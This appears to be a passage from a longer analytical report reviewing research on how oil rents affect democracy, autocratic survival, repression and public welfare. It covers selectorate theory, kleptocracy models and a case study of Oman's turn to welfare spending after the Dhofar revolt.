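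Andersen and Ross acknowledge that the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it caused the change. Their fixed-effects estimates also vary a lot with the assumed date of the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by 1 point over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They think both figures are too low, because the model includes established democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm. Still, they calculate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy among oil producers after 1984.

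Studies of oil discoveries and prices mostly support some effect. The economist Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), estimated that three decades after a country finds 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, its democracy score is below its previous trend by almost 20 per cent of the scale. Few countries have found nearly that much. Kristopher Ramsay (2011) used natural disasters that disrupted oil production to isolate changes in the price, and also found that more oil income reduced democracy. But Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave (2014) followed seven countries that the 1973 price shock turned into rentier states, and their results, according to Herb (2017) in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, support the view that the effect of rent depends heavily on the country.

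### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

A dictatorship can give way to another dictatorship instead of a democracy, for instance when army officers seize power and form a junta. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) counts these outcomes separately, using data on autocracies in 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In an average year, 2.2 per cent of the regimes gave way to democracy and 2.4 per cent to another dictatorship.

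They also split each country's oil income into its long-run average and its yearly departures from that average. Countries with high average oil income were less likely to become democratic, but when a country's own oil income rose, its chance of democratisation didn't clearly change. The estimate is too imprecise to show that oil has no effect, since it is compatible with a doubling of oil income either lowering or raising the odds of democratisation by a quarter.

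A rise in a country's own oil income made another dictatorship less likely to replace the regime. On the main estimate, doubling oil income lowers the odds by about a fifth, which would reduce a yearly risk of 2.4 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction in odds is 5 to 35 per cent. Wright and colleagues also found that oil income raises military spending in dictatorships, and they suggest that this spending deters coups. This is plausible, since officers with good pay and equipment have more to lose.

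Wright and colleagues also tested whether the effects changed around 1980. After 1979, oil-rich and oil-poor countries differed more in their rates of democratisation, as Andersen and Ross would expect. But changes in a country's own oil income had no clear effect on democratisation in either period. The timing therefore fits the nationalisation argument, though the evidence that oil was the cause remains weak.

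The evidence is thin partly because a common form of the fixed-effects test leaves out every country that never had the kind of transition under study, since such a country has no before and after to compare. For democratisation, this would remove 51 of the 114 countries, including many with high oil incomes. If oil has kept the Saudi monarchy in power all along, a researcher who uses this test leaves out the best evidence of that effect. Wright and colleagues used a method that keeps those countries in, and still found no clear effect of changes in oil income on democratisation.

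### Repression

Some long-lived dictatorships kill and torture far more people than others, so how long a regime lasts is a poor guide to how safe its people are. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression costs a government less when its revenue doesn't come from its citizens. Jailing or killing productive people deprives a ruler of the taxes they would have paid and may lead others to flee or hide their income, but a ruler funded by oil loses little revenue in these ways.

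DeMeritt and Young's *A political economy of human rights* tests the argument on violations of personal integrity rights, which protect people's physical safety from the state. Greater reliance on oil is associated with more of these violations in every version of the model and across different indicators. This consistency suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of indicator, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation. A civil war can lead to mass killing and also increase reliance on oil by wrecking the rest of the economy.

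A government's need for people's work does not reliably protect them either. Stalin's government depended on Soviet labour for almost everything and still shot or imprisoned millions of workers. The revenue argument identifies one restraint on a ruler, and the strength of that restraint depends on how much the ruler fears the victims and how easily other workers can replace them.

Ross (2001) found that countries with larger oil exports spent more of their income on the military but didn't have a larger share of their workers in the armed forces. Ethnic tension didn't explain the spending, which makes it a little more likely that rulers were guarding against their own populations.

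### Health and schooling

Whether oil seems to help or harm health and schooling depends largely on how researchers measure oil wealth. Thorvaldur Gylfason (2001) found lower secondary enrolment, fewer expected years of schooling for girls and less public spending on education in countries where natural resources made up more of national wealth. But a country that has neglected its schools for decades will have little other wealth, so its resource share will be high whatever effect oil has had. Jean-Philippe Stijns (2006) instead measured resource wealth and rents per head, and found that both were associated with more schooling. Many of the studies that find harm to health also mistakenly hold GDP constant.

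Cotet and Tsui (2013) avoid that error. Using worldwide data on oil discoveries and production, they found that infant mortality fell further and life expectancy rose more in countries with more oil. Pineda and Rodríguez (2010) found that countries rich in resources also made larger gains in human development between 1970 and 2005, especially in health and education. The evidence for an average benefit is better than the evidence for harm.

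Even when oil money benefits citizens on average, the benefit can be small relative to the amount spent. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from offshore oil. Offshore production has little direct effect on the local economy, so comparing municipalities that receive different amounts comes close to isolating the effect of government revenue. Municipalities with more royalties reported much higher spending on housing, schools, health and other services, but living conditions improved far less than one would expect from that spending, if at all. Brazil's mayors face elections, so dictatorship can't explain the gap.

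### Experiments on taxation

Oil changes so much about a country at once that national statistics can't isolate the effect of not paying tax. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) isolates it with an experiment on 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. A public awareness campaign led a random part of the group to think of the district's budget as tax money and the rest to see it as a windfall. The tax group made more effort to monitor the budget and was more willing to take political action against the incumbent government. The gap narrowed when people learned how the district was spending the money, because this made the windfall group care more about misuse. So part of the taxation effect may come from people not knowing how the money is spent, and a free press could inform them even in an oil state.

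In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in randomly selected neighbourhoods. The share of owners paying rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent, and the share of residents who attended a government town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government's performance rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent. Participation rose even though most owners still did not pay. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to see the government as more capable and more legitimate, so the attempt to tax them seems to have persuaded people that the government was worth dealing with.

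These experiments are the best evidence that taxation makes people demand more from a government, but they don't show that the government then treats them better. The government had also invited people to the meetings in Kananga, and attending those is much less than forcing a ruler to share power. The experiments therefore don't answer Waterbury's objection that taxes in the Middle East set off revolts without producing representative government. Together with Ross's 17 per cent, they suggest that the taxation effect is real but too small to explain why oil dictatorships last.

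### Which averages to use in a forecast

Specialists disagree about how oil affects government on average. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, writes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Anar Ahmadov (2014) pooled the results of 29 studies of oil and democracy and found a negative association on average, though it differed between regions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), argue that any political curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere survive. They also think very few studies credibly address reverse causation.

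Part of their argument is that oil helped determine which countries exist. Without it, a larger neighbour might have absorbed a tiny sheikhdom such as Qatar, which would then be missing from the data. The data therefore include the small monarchies that oil helped to survive but lack the oil-poor ones that would be the natural comparison. Smith and Waldner report that the curse disappears once they correct for this.

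Other results suggest that their claim is too narrow. When Ross controlled separately for the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by about 60 per cent but remained significant. Wright and colleagues excluded the Middle East and North Africa and still found that oil-rich dictatorships were less likely than others to become democratic, by nearly the same margin. But both tests compare different countries, so neither can rule out some other cause.

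Herb doubts that one worldwide average means much, because rent affects politics through many channels, some of which work in opposite directions. If oil lengthened half of all dictatorships and shortened the rest by as much, the average effect would be zero and would describe none of them. Oil's effects probably differ partly because rulers face different threats and countries had different institutions before the oil. There are too few oil states to estimate the effects of many such conditions at once, so a forecaster should start from the average but put a wide range around it.

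The most usable average is for autocrats' survival against rival autocrats, because it comes from changes within countries and has a plausible mechanism. A reasonable starting figure is that each doubling of oil income reduces the yearly risk of losing power to such rivals by about a fifth. The effect on democratisation is harder to estimate, because the raw rates since 1980 imply that oil cuts the yearly chance by nearly 60 per cent, while comparisons within countries don't clearly show any cut. A reduction of about a third, with a range from zero to 60 per cent, is a fair compromise, but it is a judgment, not an estimate from any one study.

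A forecast for health and schooling should start from a modest improvement over what the same country would have had without the rent, but there is a good chance that much of the money does nothing for the population. Repression is probably somewhat worse under a regime that lives on rent than under a similar regime that lives on taxes, though nobody has isolated the effect of the revenue well enough to say by how much.

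## Modelling why a ruler would pay for people who bring in no revenue

The averages combine rulers who spent their oil money in opposite ways. One way to see why they differed is to work out what a ruler would do if they wanted only to stay in power and control as much money as possible. No real ruler is that simple, but the exercise helps identify which facts about a country should matter.

### Whom the ruler has to pay

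The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, built selectorate theory on these assumptions in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. Where voters elect a president directly, *S* is roughly all adults and *W* is about half of them. A British prime minister needs about half the voters in half the districts, so *W* is about a quarter of *S*. A military junta may need the support of only a few senior officers.

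The ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose $100 million would pay for clinics worth $200 a year to every resident. A coalition of 1,000 people would rather have the cash, which comes to $100,000 each. A coalition of a million would get only $100 each in cash, so its members prefer the clinics. Members value the two options equally when the coalition has 500,000 people. The decision doesn't depend on how much the clinics are worth to people outside the coalition.

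A small coalition is also cheap to keep loyal. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters the whole budget today, but can't credibly promise to keep them on, because new rulers tend to replace the people who helped them into power. If the coalition is tiny and the selectorate is large, a defector has almost no chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition.

A simplified version of the model, with private rewards only, shows roughly how much the ruler must pay supporters. Suppose supporters value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, which makes a steady yearly payment worth ten times a single one. If a challenger offers the whole budget once, and almost nothing afterwards, the ruler can match the offer by paying the coalition 10 per cent of the budget every year. If defectors had an even chance of staying in the coalition, as they might in a democracy, the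 ruler would have to pay about 18 per cent. The ruler controls the rest and could spend it on palaces or hospitals, since the theory doesn't specify what the ruler wants it for.

### Buying off a revolt or preventing it

The people outside the coalition may revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add this danger to the theory. In slightly simplified notation, they write the government's revenue as

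*R* + *N* · *t* · *f*(*g*)

where *R* is revenue that needs hardly any work from citizens, such as oil rent or foreign aid. *N* is the number of taxpayers, *t* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is what each taxpayer produces when the government supplies an amount *g* of public goods. Better public goods raise the second term, which is the return on investment that Drago and Laine describe, but they do nothing for *R*.

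Public goods make people more content, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise against the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods. A threatened ruler can therefore supply more public goods until people no longer want to revolt, or cut the coordination goods until a revolt would probably fail.

Whether a ruler suppresses coordination goods or expands public goods depends partly on the size of the coalition. In one simulated country, a ruler with a coalition of fewer than 39 people faces no credible revolt, because the population has too few public goods to organise one. A ruler with a coalition of more than 662 faces none either, because people are fairly satisfied. Between those sizes, the ruler suppresses coordination goods if the coalition is smaller than 494 and expands public goods if it is larger. These thresholds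 are specific to the simulation, but the reason for the pattern is general. A ruler who suppresses coordination goods has to compensate the coalition with private goods for what it loses, which costs more for a larger coalition.

The choice also depends on where the revenue comes from. Suppose that suppressing coordination goods cuts taxable output by 20 per cent and the tax rate stays the same. A state with revenue of 100, all from tax, loses 20. A state that gets 90 from rents and 10 from tax loses only 2. If the security gained from suppression is worth 5 to each ruler, only the ruler of the second state will suppress. A ruler whose state raised 25 from tax would be indifferent.

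The example assumes that suppression doesn't reduce the rents. That is usually reasonable for oil, but a revenue source that needs few workers can still depend heavily on those few. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's exports drastically, which helped to bring down the shah.

Rents also give people more reason to revolt. In a state with a small coalition, most citizens get little of the oil money, but they could expect a much larger share if they replaced the ruler with a democratic government. In the model, more rent therefore tends to produce threats in a wider range of countries and makes rulers more likely to respond with suppression.

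The mathematical model has a single quantity, *g*, for all public goods, so a ruler who wants to restrict the press has to cut clinics too. Real governments can do one without the other, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith themselves note that public health does little to help people organise. The model therefore doesn't show that rents make rulers neglect health care, and so the argument about cheap suppression is compatible with the Gulf monarchies, which have low child mortality and little political freedom. Schooling is a harder case for the argument because it does help people organise.

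### What the tests found

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, the working paper for their 2010 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined how long individual leaders stay in power. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, the risk of removal after five years in office was less than a sixth of the risk in the first month. For leaders with the largest coalitions, the risk after five years was only 4 per cent lower than in the first month.

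For leaders with small coalitions, a one-standard-deviation rise in mass unrest over three years increased the risk of removal by about 20–30 per cent. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP roughly halved that risk, and extra oil exports worth the same share cut it by about a fifth. None of these had a clear effect on leaders with large coalitions.

The oil result is fragile. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and was no longer significant at that level when the model also included foreign aid. It also relies on oil's share of GDP, which bad government can raise. The result for non-tax revenue is stronger, but the correlation between non-tax revenue and oil exports was only 0.12, so it isn't mainly a finding about oil.

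The measure of coalition size is also crude. A country gets one point each for a civilian government, a ruler who didn't inherit the post or win it in a rigged election, open recruitment to the top job, and competitive parties. The total, divided by four, is *W*. An absolute monarchy with a civilian government scores 0.25 whether the king depends on a few dozen relatives or thousands of officials. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, argue that such flaws cast doubt on the theory's central findings about how long rulers stay in power. They also question whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in dictatorships where no formal institution governs succession.

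The 2008 paper tested suppression directly, using an index of coordination goods that included civil liberties and access to radio. In states with the smallest coalitions where unrest had been rising, extra oil or aid worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with an index about a fifth of a standard deviation lower five years later. In states with the largest coalitions, there was no clear association.

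However, the model also implies that free revenue should have no effect where unrest has been falling, but the estimated effect of oil was slightly larger there. Rulers with oil may suppress coordination goods before any protest begins, or these countries may be less free for some other reason. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is stronger evidence that oil goes with suppression than that suppression is a response to revolt.

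Some evidence suggests that coordination goods help people protest. In small-coalition states, unrest rose slightly more with a one-step improvement in press freedom, such as from "not free" to "partly free", than with a serious earthquake. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use earthquakes as a comparison because no ruler can prevent them.

Oil also seems to change how regimes respond to unrest. On one set of estimates for the smallest coalitions, rising unrest leads to a larger coalition if the country exports no oil, and to a smaller one if net oil exports exceed about 6 per cent of GDP. The changes are tiny, though. In a country that exports no oil, a one-unit rise in the unrest index adds about 0.02 to *W*, on a scale from 0 to 1, over three years.

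Threats from insiders have a different effect from threats of mass revolt. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used data on about 160 countries and a finer measure of *W*. They estimated each leader's yearly risk of facing a revolution or a coup, then checked how the coalition changed. A 10-percentage-point increase in the estimated risk of revolution went with a rise of about 0.014 in *W*, while the same increase in coup risk went with a fall of about 0.039. The study didn't include resource rents, and its models predicted revolutions and coups poorly.

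A frightened ruler won't necessarily look after the public. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein read out the names of 68 alleged plotters at a meeting of leading officials. Guards removed them from the room, and the government later executed 22 of them. The plot was probably invented, but the purge left a smaller coalition of people who knew how disloyalty would be punished.

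### When generosity pays

Generosity needs a model of its own. Let *n* be the number of citizens and *c* the yearly cost of looking after each one. Let *V* be the value to the ruler of staying in power, and Δ*p* the amount by which generosity reduces the yearly chance of losing it. A purely selfish ruler pays when

Δ*p* · *V* > *c* · *n*

Suppose two oil states each have a million citizens, and decent services cost $2,000 per citizen a year, or $2 billion per state. Each ruler values staying in power as much as ten years of rent.

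| | Rents of $10,000 per citizen | Rents of $40,000 per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of services | $2 billion, 20% of rents | $2 billion, 5% of rents |
| Value of staying in power | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Gain if services don't affect the risk | $0: ruler doesn't pay | $0: ruler doesn't pay |
| Gain if they cut the risk by 1 percentage point | $1 billion: ruler doesn't pay | $4 billion: ruler pays |
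| Gain if they cut the risk by 3 percentage points | $3 billion: ruler pays | $12 billion: ruler pays |

The richer ruler can afford the services much more easily and has more to lose. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) likewise argues that resource booms raise the value of being in power. The services are therefore worth buying for the richer ruler if they cut the yearly risk by more than half a percentage point, while the poorer ruler needs a cut of more than two points. If they don't reduce the risk, neither ruler has a selfish reason to pay. Higher rents make the services easier to afford and strengthen an existing motive to provide them, but they don't create that motive.

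Rents in Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both slightly above $8,000 per head. If decent services cost $1,000 per head and each ruler valued power at ten years' rent, providing them would have been worthwhile for either ruler only if it cut his risk of losing power by about 1.2 percentage points. The level of rents therefore can't explain why only Oman's ruler paid. Either spending on services reduced the risk more in Oman, as Eibl and Hertog believe, or the sultan cared more about his people.

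Even when the inequality holds, the ruler may have a cheaper way to stay safe. Suppose the richer ruler faces a 3 per cent yearly risk of overthrow, which services costing $2 billion would eliminate. Removing that risk is worth $12 billion to the ruler, so the services are worth buying if there is no alternative. But if police and censorship costing $500 million would cut the risk to 0.3 per cent, services could then remove only the last 0.3 points, which is worth $1.2 billion. A selfish ruler would pay for the police and censorship but not the services. Better repression can therefore lead a ruler to stop providing services, even when the ruler has plenty of money and the people are as angry as before.

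The ruler can also pay fewer people. If 50,000 soldiers and residents of the capital are the only real danger, giving them $20,000 each costs $1 billion, half as much as services for everyone. Universal welfare makes sense to a selfish ruler if the danger is widespread, or if nobody can tell where it will come from.

Concern for the people is a second motive, and its effect depends on the amount of rent itself. Suppose that a ruler gets 0.3 units of satisfaction from giving a dollar to a citizen. In the poorer state, another dollar for the ruler's own use is worth 1 unit, so the ruler keeps it. In the richer state, where the ruler already spends more on personal use, it may be worth only 0.25 units, so the ruler gives it away. Mild concern for citizens can therefore be enough if the ruler is rich enough, but a ruler with no concern who faces no threat gives them nothing at any level of wealth.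 This is why forecasts that assume extreme AI abundance depend so much on whether the ruler has any concern for citizens.

### How a ruler can rob almost everyone

The inequality treats the citizens as a single group. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains how a ruler can exploit nearly the whole population by preventing groups within it from acting together.

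Suppose the north and south of a country can remove the ruler only if they cooperate, and each would gain 10 by doing so. If the north proposes a revolt, the ruler offers the south 12 to stay out and raises taxes on the north as punishment. The south accepts, so the north ends up worse off than if it had kept quiet. Because the north expects this, it never proposes the revolt, and the ruler never has to pay the 12.

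Rents matter here because the ruler must be able to afford the offer. With only 5 to spend, the ruler couldn't have won over the south. Oil money sitting in a foreign bank account can therefore protect a kleptocrat without any of it reaching the citizens. Even if they all hate the ruler, welfare would add little to the ruler's safety because they already can't act together. In this model, kleptocracy is also more likely when opposition groups are short-sighted and the economy is unproductive. Acemoglu and colleagues give Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic as examples.

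This strategy should work less well against a movement that already unites both regions, because the ruler can no longer bargain with the south separately. Welfare then becomes more attractive to the ruler, though repression remains an alternative. The models of kleptocracy and generosity are compatible because they describe the same selfish ruler facing populations with different abilities to organise.

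*Beyond Divide and Rule* (De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas, 2017) models a case worse than neglect, in which a weak ruler may gain from letting ethnic groups fight each other. The war shrinks production and therefore the tax base, but it lets the ruler put more resources into raising the tax rate. Large natural resources strengthen this incentive, especially when they are unequally distributed between the groups. Data from many countries fit this prediction.

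### Motives the models leave out

All these models, apart from the adjustment for concern, leave out affection. A ruler may feel responsible for citizens in general, or only for relatives and people from the same region. If it is only the narrower group, affection could lead the ruler to treat everyone else worse.

Religion can also lead a ruler to give. Islam makes charity a duty, and a Gulf monarch may sincerely believe in that duty. Fulfilling it can also help him politically, since clerics and citizens who share the belief may turn against a ruler who ignores the poor.

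Many rulers want others to admire them, at home or abroad, and to remember them well. This desire favours visible spending, which may go to a national hospital or equally to monuments while village clinics go without nurses.

Once a welfare system exists, officials keep running it out of habit, and citizens come to regard free health care as a right. Abolishing the system may then be dangerous, even for a ruler who never needed to introduce it, because losing benefits can provoke people who would have stayed quiet if they had never had them. When forecasting how a new regime will behave, analysts therefore shouldn't assume that an established monarchy's spending shows what its ruler would choose from scratch.

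These motives are hard to separate from fear, because a devout ruler and a frightened one may build the same hospital. Selectorate theory makes the problem worse by predicting that rulers act before a revolt breaks out, so even a peaceful, generous country can count as a case of successful prevention. To test the theory fairly, researchers need evidence of the threat that is independent of the spending, and they have to check that the threat came before the spending.

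## Checking for threats from below: Oman and the worldwide test

Eibl and Hertog looked for evidence of threats from below in British diplomatic files on Oman, and then in expert ratings of political movements around the world. They argue that the oil-rich rulers who were generous to their citizens feared revolution and had enough money to pay for both soldiers and schools.

### Why a revolt would make an oil ruler generous

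Eibl and Hertog begin with the selfish ruler of the formal models, who pays for schools and clinics only if they help the ruler stay in power. They help when the ruler faces a centre-seeking threat, meaning an organised mass movement that wants to replace the national government, because welfare can win over the people the movement needs as supporters.

A plot among generals wouldn't lead to welfare for the population, since the ruler can buy off a few generals without building clinics. Eibl and Hertog also doubt that a brief riot leads to lasting welfare. A permanent organisation is more dangerous because it can recruit, learn from its failures and choose when to strike. It needn't be at war with the government. In their data, only 14 per cent of the country-years with a serious threat also had a civil war.

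Separatists usually want to govern themselves, so better hospitals across the whole country won't satisfy them. Governments tend to send the army instead, and some withdraw services from the rebel region as punishment.

Oil matters because a revolt also forces the ruler to spend more on security. Suppose soldiers and schools each cost an extra 10. A ruler with only 10 to spare has to choose between them or tax wealthy supporters. An oil ruler with 60 to spare can pay for both and keep 40. The ruler could offer elections instead, but welfare lets the ruler keep control of the government and the remaining rent.

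The theory therefore predicts that welfare will improve in oil states that face a centre-seeking threat. It makes no firm prediction for oil states with separatists or for poor states with centre-seeking movements. In poor states with separatists, welfare should get worse if it changes at all.

### Oman before and after the 1970 coup

Sultan Said bin Taimur hated debt, and he remained stingy after the oil money began to arrive. In 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent of spending for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education. At the end of his reign, according to Anglim (2023) in *Securing Oman for Development*, the country had a million people and two small hospitals.

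Said had reasons for this besides thrift. *Jebel Akhdar and Dhofar* (Newsinger 1998) reports that Said told the British commander of his army in the late 1950s that clinics would reduce infant mortality, which would increase the number of poor people and so cause unrest. Of schools, he said, "That is why you lost India." The formal models attribute much the same fear of educated subjects to rulers in general.

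In 1965 a revolt began in Dhofar, a southern region hundreds of miles from the capital. The rebels first fought for Dhofar alone, but in 1968 they adopted Marxism and set out to overthrow the sultan and the other Gulf monarchs. Most of the fighters cared less about Marx than about hunger, oppression and the movement's promise of a better life. They could also see that people in neighbouring oil states lived much better.

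A second revolutionary group appeared in 1969 and organised young Omanis in the north, where most of the population lived. That December the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971 and deplored his refusal to build the schools and hospitals that might have made him more popular. In mid-1970 the new group attacked the armed forces in the north. Said's son Qaboos deposed him that July with British help.

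Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies within days. Eibl and Hertog report that the number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973 the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, to 46 million rials, and grew another 70 per cent in 1972.

Security spending rose as well. In 1975 the government spent more than 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security. The remaining 55 per cent was still more than three times the entire 1973 budget.

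British diplomats thought the policy was working. They reported in 1970 that civilian government was starting to win Dhofaris back, and in 1975 that the sultan's generosity to rebels who changed sides amounted to a continuous political settlement. But the army was also growing, and Iranian troops fought in the war from late 1972. The government won in 1976, and nobody can say how much of the victory was due to welfare.

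The diplomatic files are better evidence about motive. In 1971 a British envoy recorded that Qaboos fully realised how important rapid development was to the stability of his state. Diplomats had complained freely about his father in confidential reports, so they had little reason to flatter Qaboos.

### Britain, the new sultan and the money

The Omani case doesn't fit the theory perfectly. From 1967 Said had both oil money and a revolt, and he still refused to spend. The threat worked by getting him replaced. A forecaster who expects frightened rulers to become generous should allow for some who don't, and ask whether anyone can remove them.

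In Oman, Britain was able to help depose the ruler. The historian Gardner's *Defense Sales and British Security Assistance to Oman, 1975–81* concludes that Qaboos would not have become ruler in 1970 without British support. Al-Bab's *A very British coup* (2009), which reports on a BBC investigation, describes instructions to British forces in Oman to switch allegiance if the coup succeeded. *Muscat and Oman*, AGDA's archive entry for Britain's file on the coup, lists an order for the sultan's armed forces to help Qaboos depose Said even if the first attempt failed.

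Britain's wishes alone don't seem to explain why Oman got its schools. British advisers had been urging Said to build schools and clinics for years, with little effect. The difference by 1970 was that the revolutionaries looked likely to win, which gave Britain a reason to act. Qaboos went on requesting projects himself after Britain's protectorate treaty with Oman ended in 1971.

The change of ruler is a more serious rival explanation. In 1966 Qaboos was already complaining in private that his father was cut off from the people. Qaboos was Said's only son, and Said died in October 1972, so without the coup he might have taken the throne only a little over two years later than he did. If he would have built the schools anyway, the revolt only brought them forward. The evidence from Oman can't rule this out, though he might have been in much less of a hurry after a peaceful succession.

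The oil price rise came in 1973, too late to explain the first burst of spending. Hunt and Phillips (2017), in *Becoming a 'Positive Outlier'*, note that the rise nearly quadrupled Oman's oil revenue, which helps explain why the expansion could continue on such a scale. They also stress the contribution of educated Omanis whom the 1964 revolution in Zanzibar had driven out. These returnees staffed much of the new civil service. Equatorial Guinea had lost many of its educated people under Macías, so even a frightened Obiang would have found it harder to copy Oman.

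Hunt and Phillips also warn that interviews with Omanis who grew up with the country's official history may exaggerate how much depended on Qaboos. That history gives him almost all the credit for Oman's transformation and leaves out Britain's part in crushing the revolt.

Other Gulf monarchies help a little to separate these explanations. Abu Dhabi's 1966 coup, like Oman's, was backed by Britain and replaced a stingy ruler with a generous one. But Saudi Arabia was never a British protectorate, and its Crown Prince Faisal responded to Arab nationalist plots in 1962 by promising welfare and political reform, though he delivered only the welfare. In Bahrain, where nationalists had formed their own militia in 1956, more than half of government spending went to health and education by 1964. British officials worried that free schooling cost too much, but the ruler kept it.

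The Gulf's oil monarchies aren't independent cases, because they watched one another and all faced the same wave of Arab nationalism. The Gulf therefore has no unthreatened oil monarchy to compare them with.

### How the worldwide test works

Eibl and Hertog therefore turned to a worldwide sample from 1950 onwards. The Varieties of Democracy project asks experts to rate each country's anti-system movements from 0 to 4. Such movements have a mass base, want to change the political system fundamentally and operate outside normal elections. A rating of 3 or more means a substantial threat to the regime. Eibl and Hertog count leftist, rightist and religious movements as centre-seeking, and movements for secession or autonomy as separatist. Once a country has faced a substantial threat, they treat it as threatened in every later year.

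A country counts as oil-rich if it has consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per head and began production before 2000. Threats that began more than five years before the oil money don't count, since they probably had little influence on how the government later spent it.

To estimate what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat, the study builds an artificial comparison country. It first uses countries that never faced such a threat to estimate trends that many countries share, such as the worldwide spread of secondary schooling. It then measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat began, using at least ten years of data. Finally, it projects those trends forward and compares the projection with what happened over the next 15 years.

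For example, suppose a country had 10 per cent of teenagers in secondary school when a movement arose. If projected enrolment averages 20 per cent over the next 15 years and actual enrolment averages 35 per cent, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

Eibl and Hertog build their artificial countries from up to 132 real ones, most of which have little oil. The model adjusts for oil income, but it doesn't directly compare oil rulers who faced a threat with those who didn't. Their description of the results as a comparison with oil states that faced no threat is therefore a little misleading.

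### What the test found

The table gives the main estimates from Eibl and Hertog. Those in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, centre-seeking threat | Oil-rich, separatist threat | Oil-poor, centre-seeking threat | Oil-poor, separatist threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of health care, 0–4 scale | +0.25 | (+0.06) | (−0.01) | (+0.05) |
| Equality of education, 0–4 scale | +0.22 | +0.36 | (−0.09) | −0.12 |
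| Primary enrolment, percentage points | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 | +11.5 |
| Secondary enrolment, percentage points | +15.0 | (+0.4) | (−0.5) | −5.5 |
| Threatened countries per estimate | 7–16 | 3–5 | 8–16 | 4–7 |

Only oil-rich countries with centre-seeking threats improved on all four measures. The rise in secondary enrolment is large, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 18 points. The gains in equality are modest, at about a quarter of one step on a five-level scale.

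The rest of the table fits the theory less well. In oil-rich countries, separatist threats were associated with a larger gain in educational equality than centre-seeking threats were. Primary enrolment rose sharply in poor countries with separatists, where the theory predicts no improvement. Eibl and Hertog distrust their primary school results because there are few cases and many countries were already close to full enrolment.

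That is a good reason, but it also casts some doubt on the results they do trust. The 11.5-point rise in poor countries with separatists comes from four countries and looks highly significant. If the method gives a narrow interval for an estimate that its own users don't believe, its other intervals are probably too narrow as well. The secondary school result, for example, comes from only nine threatened countries.

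A second method tested whether welfare changed more after a threat in countries with more oil rent. It supports the main finding for health care, education and secondary enrolment, although the result for educational equality isn't significant in every version. The effect on secondary enrolment may be smaller than 15 points, however. In a version restricted to leftist movements, the estimates imply a gain of about 9 points for a country with $8,000 of oil rent per head. Ten points, with a wide range around it, would be a safer forecast.

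Eibl and Hertog also removed the Middle East and North Africa from the data, which matters because Oman had inspired the theory. In another check, they kept only the first country in each region to face each type of threat, in case later rulers had copied their neighbours. The main results held in both checks.

### Limits of the finding

The effect appears for leftist movements but not clearly for religious or fascist ones, which are too few to be sure about. The difference makes sense, though, because leftists usually demand what a welfare state provides. A movement that mainly wanted religious law or an end to corruption might frighten a ruler just as much without getting more clinics built.

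The effect also does not appear when mineral rents or foreign aid replace oil rents. Both are usually much smaller than oil rents, so the amount of money may matter more than its source. Still, this is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to other kinds of revenue.

Repression rose after every type of threat, in both rich and poor countries. Rulers of oil states seem to use welfare alongside the police, so a revolt may lead to both better schools and more torture.

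Threats don't arise at random either. Neglect can provoke a revolt, and a badly neglected country has more room to improve. Eibl and Hertog reply that threatened countries were on similar paths to their artificial comparisons before the threat. They also moved the supposed start of each threat back by two years and found no false effect. These checks help, but the experts often rated the movements decades later, and may have judged a movement more dangerous because they knew how strongly the government had reacted.

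Oil may also make revolts less likely to begin. *Curving the resource curse* finds that oil and gas revenue reduces the chance that a major nonviolent campaign will start, and Jack Paine (2016) argues that oil wealth prevents centre-seeking civil wars. If so, the threats that make oil rulers generous are rarer in oil states, and a forecast needs a separate estimate of how likely such a threat is.

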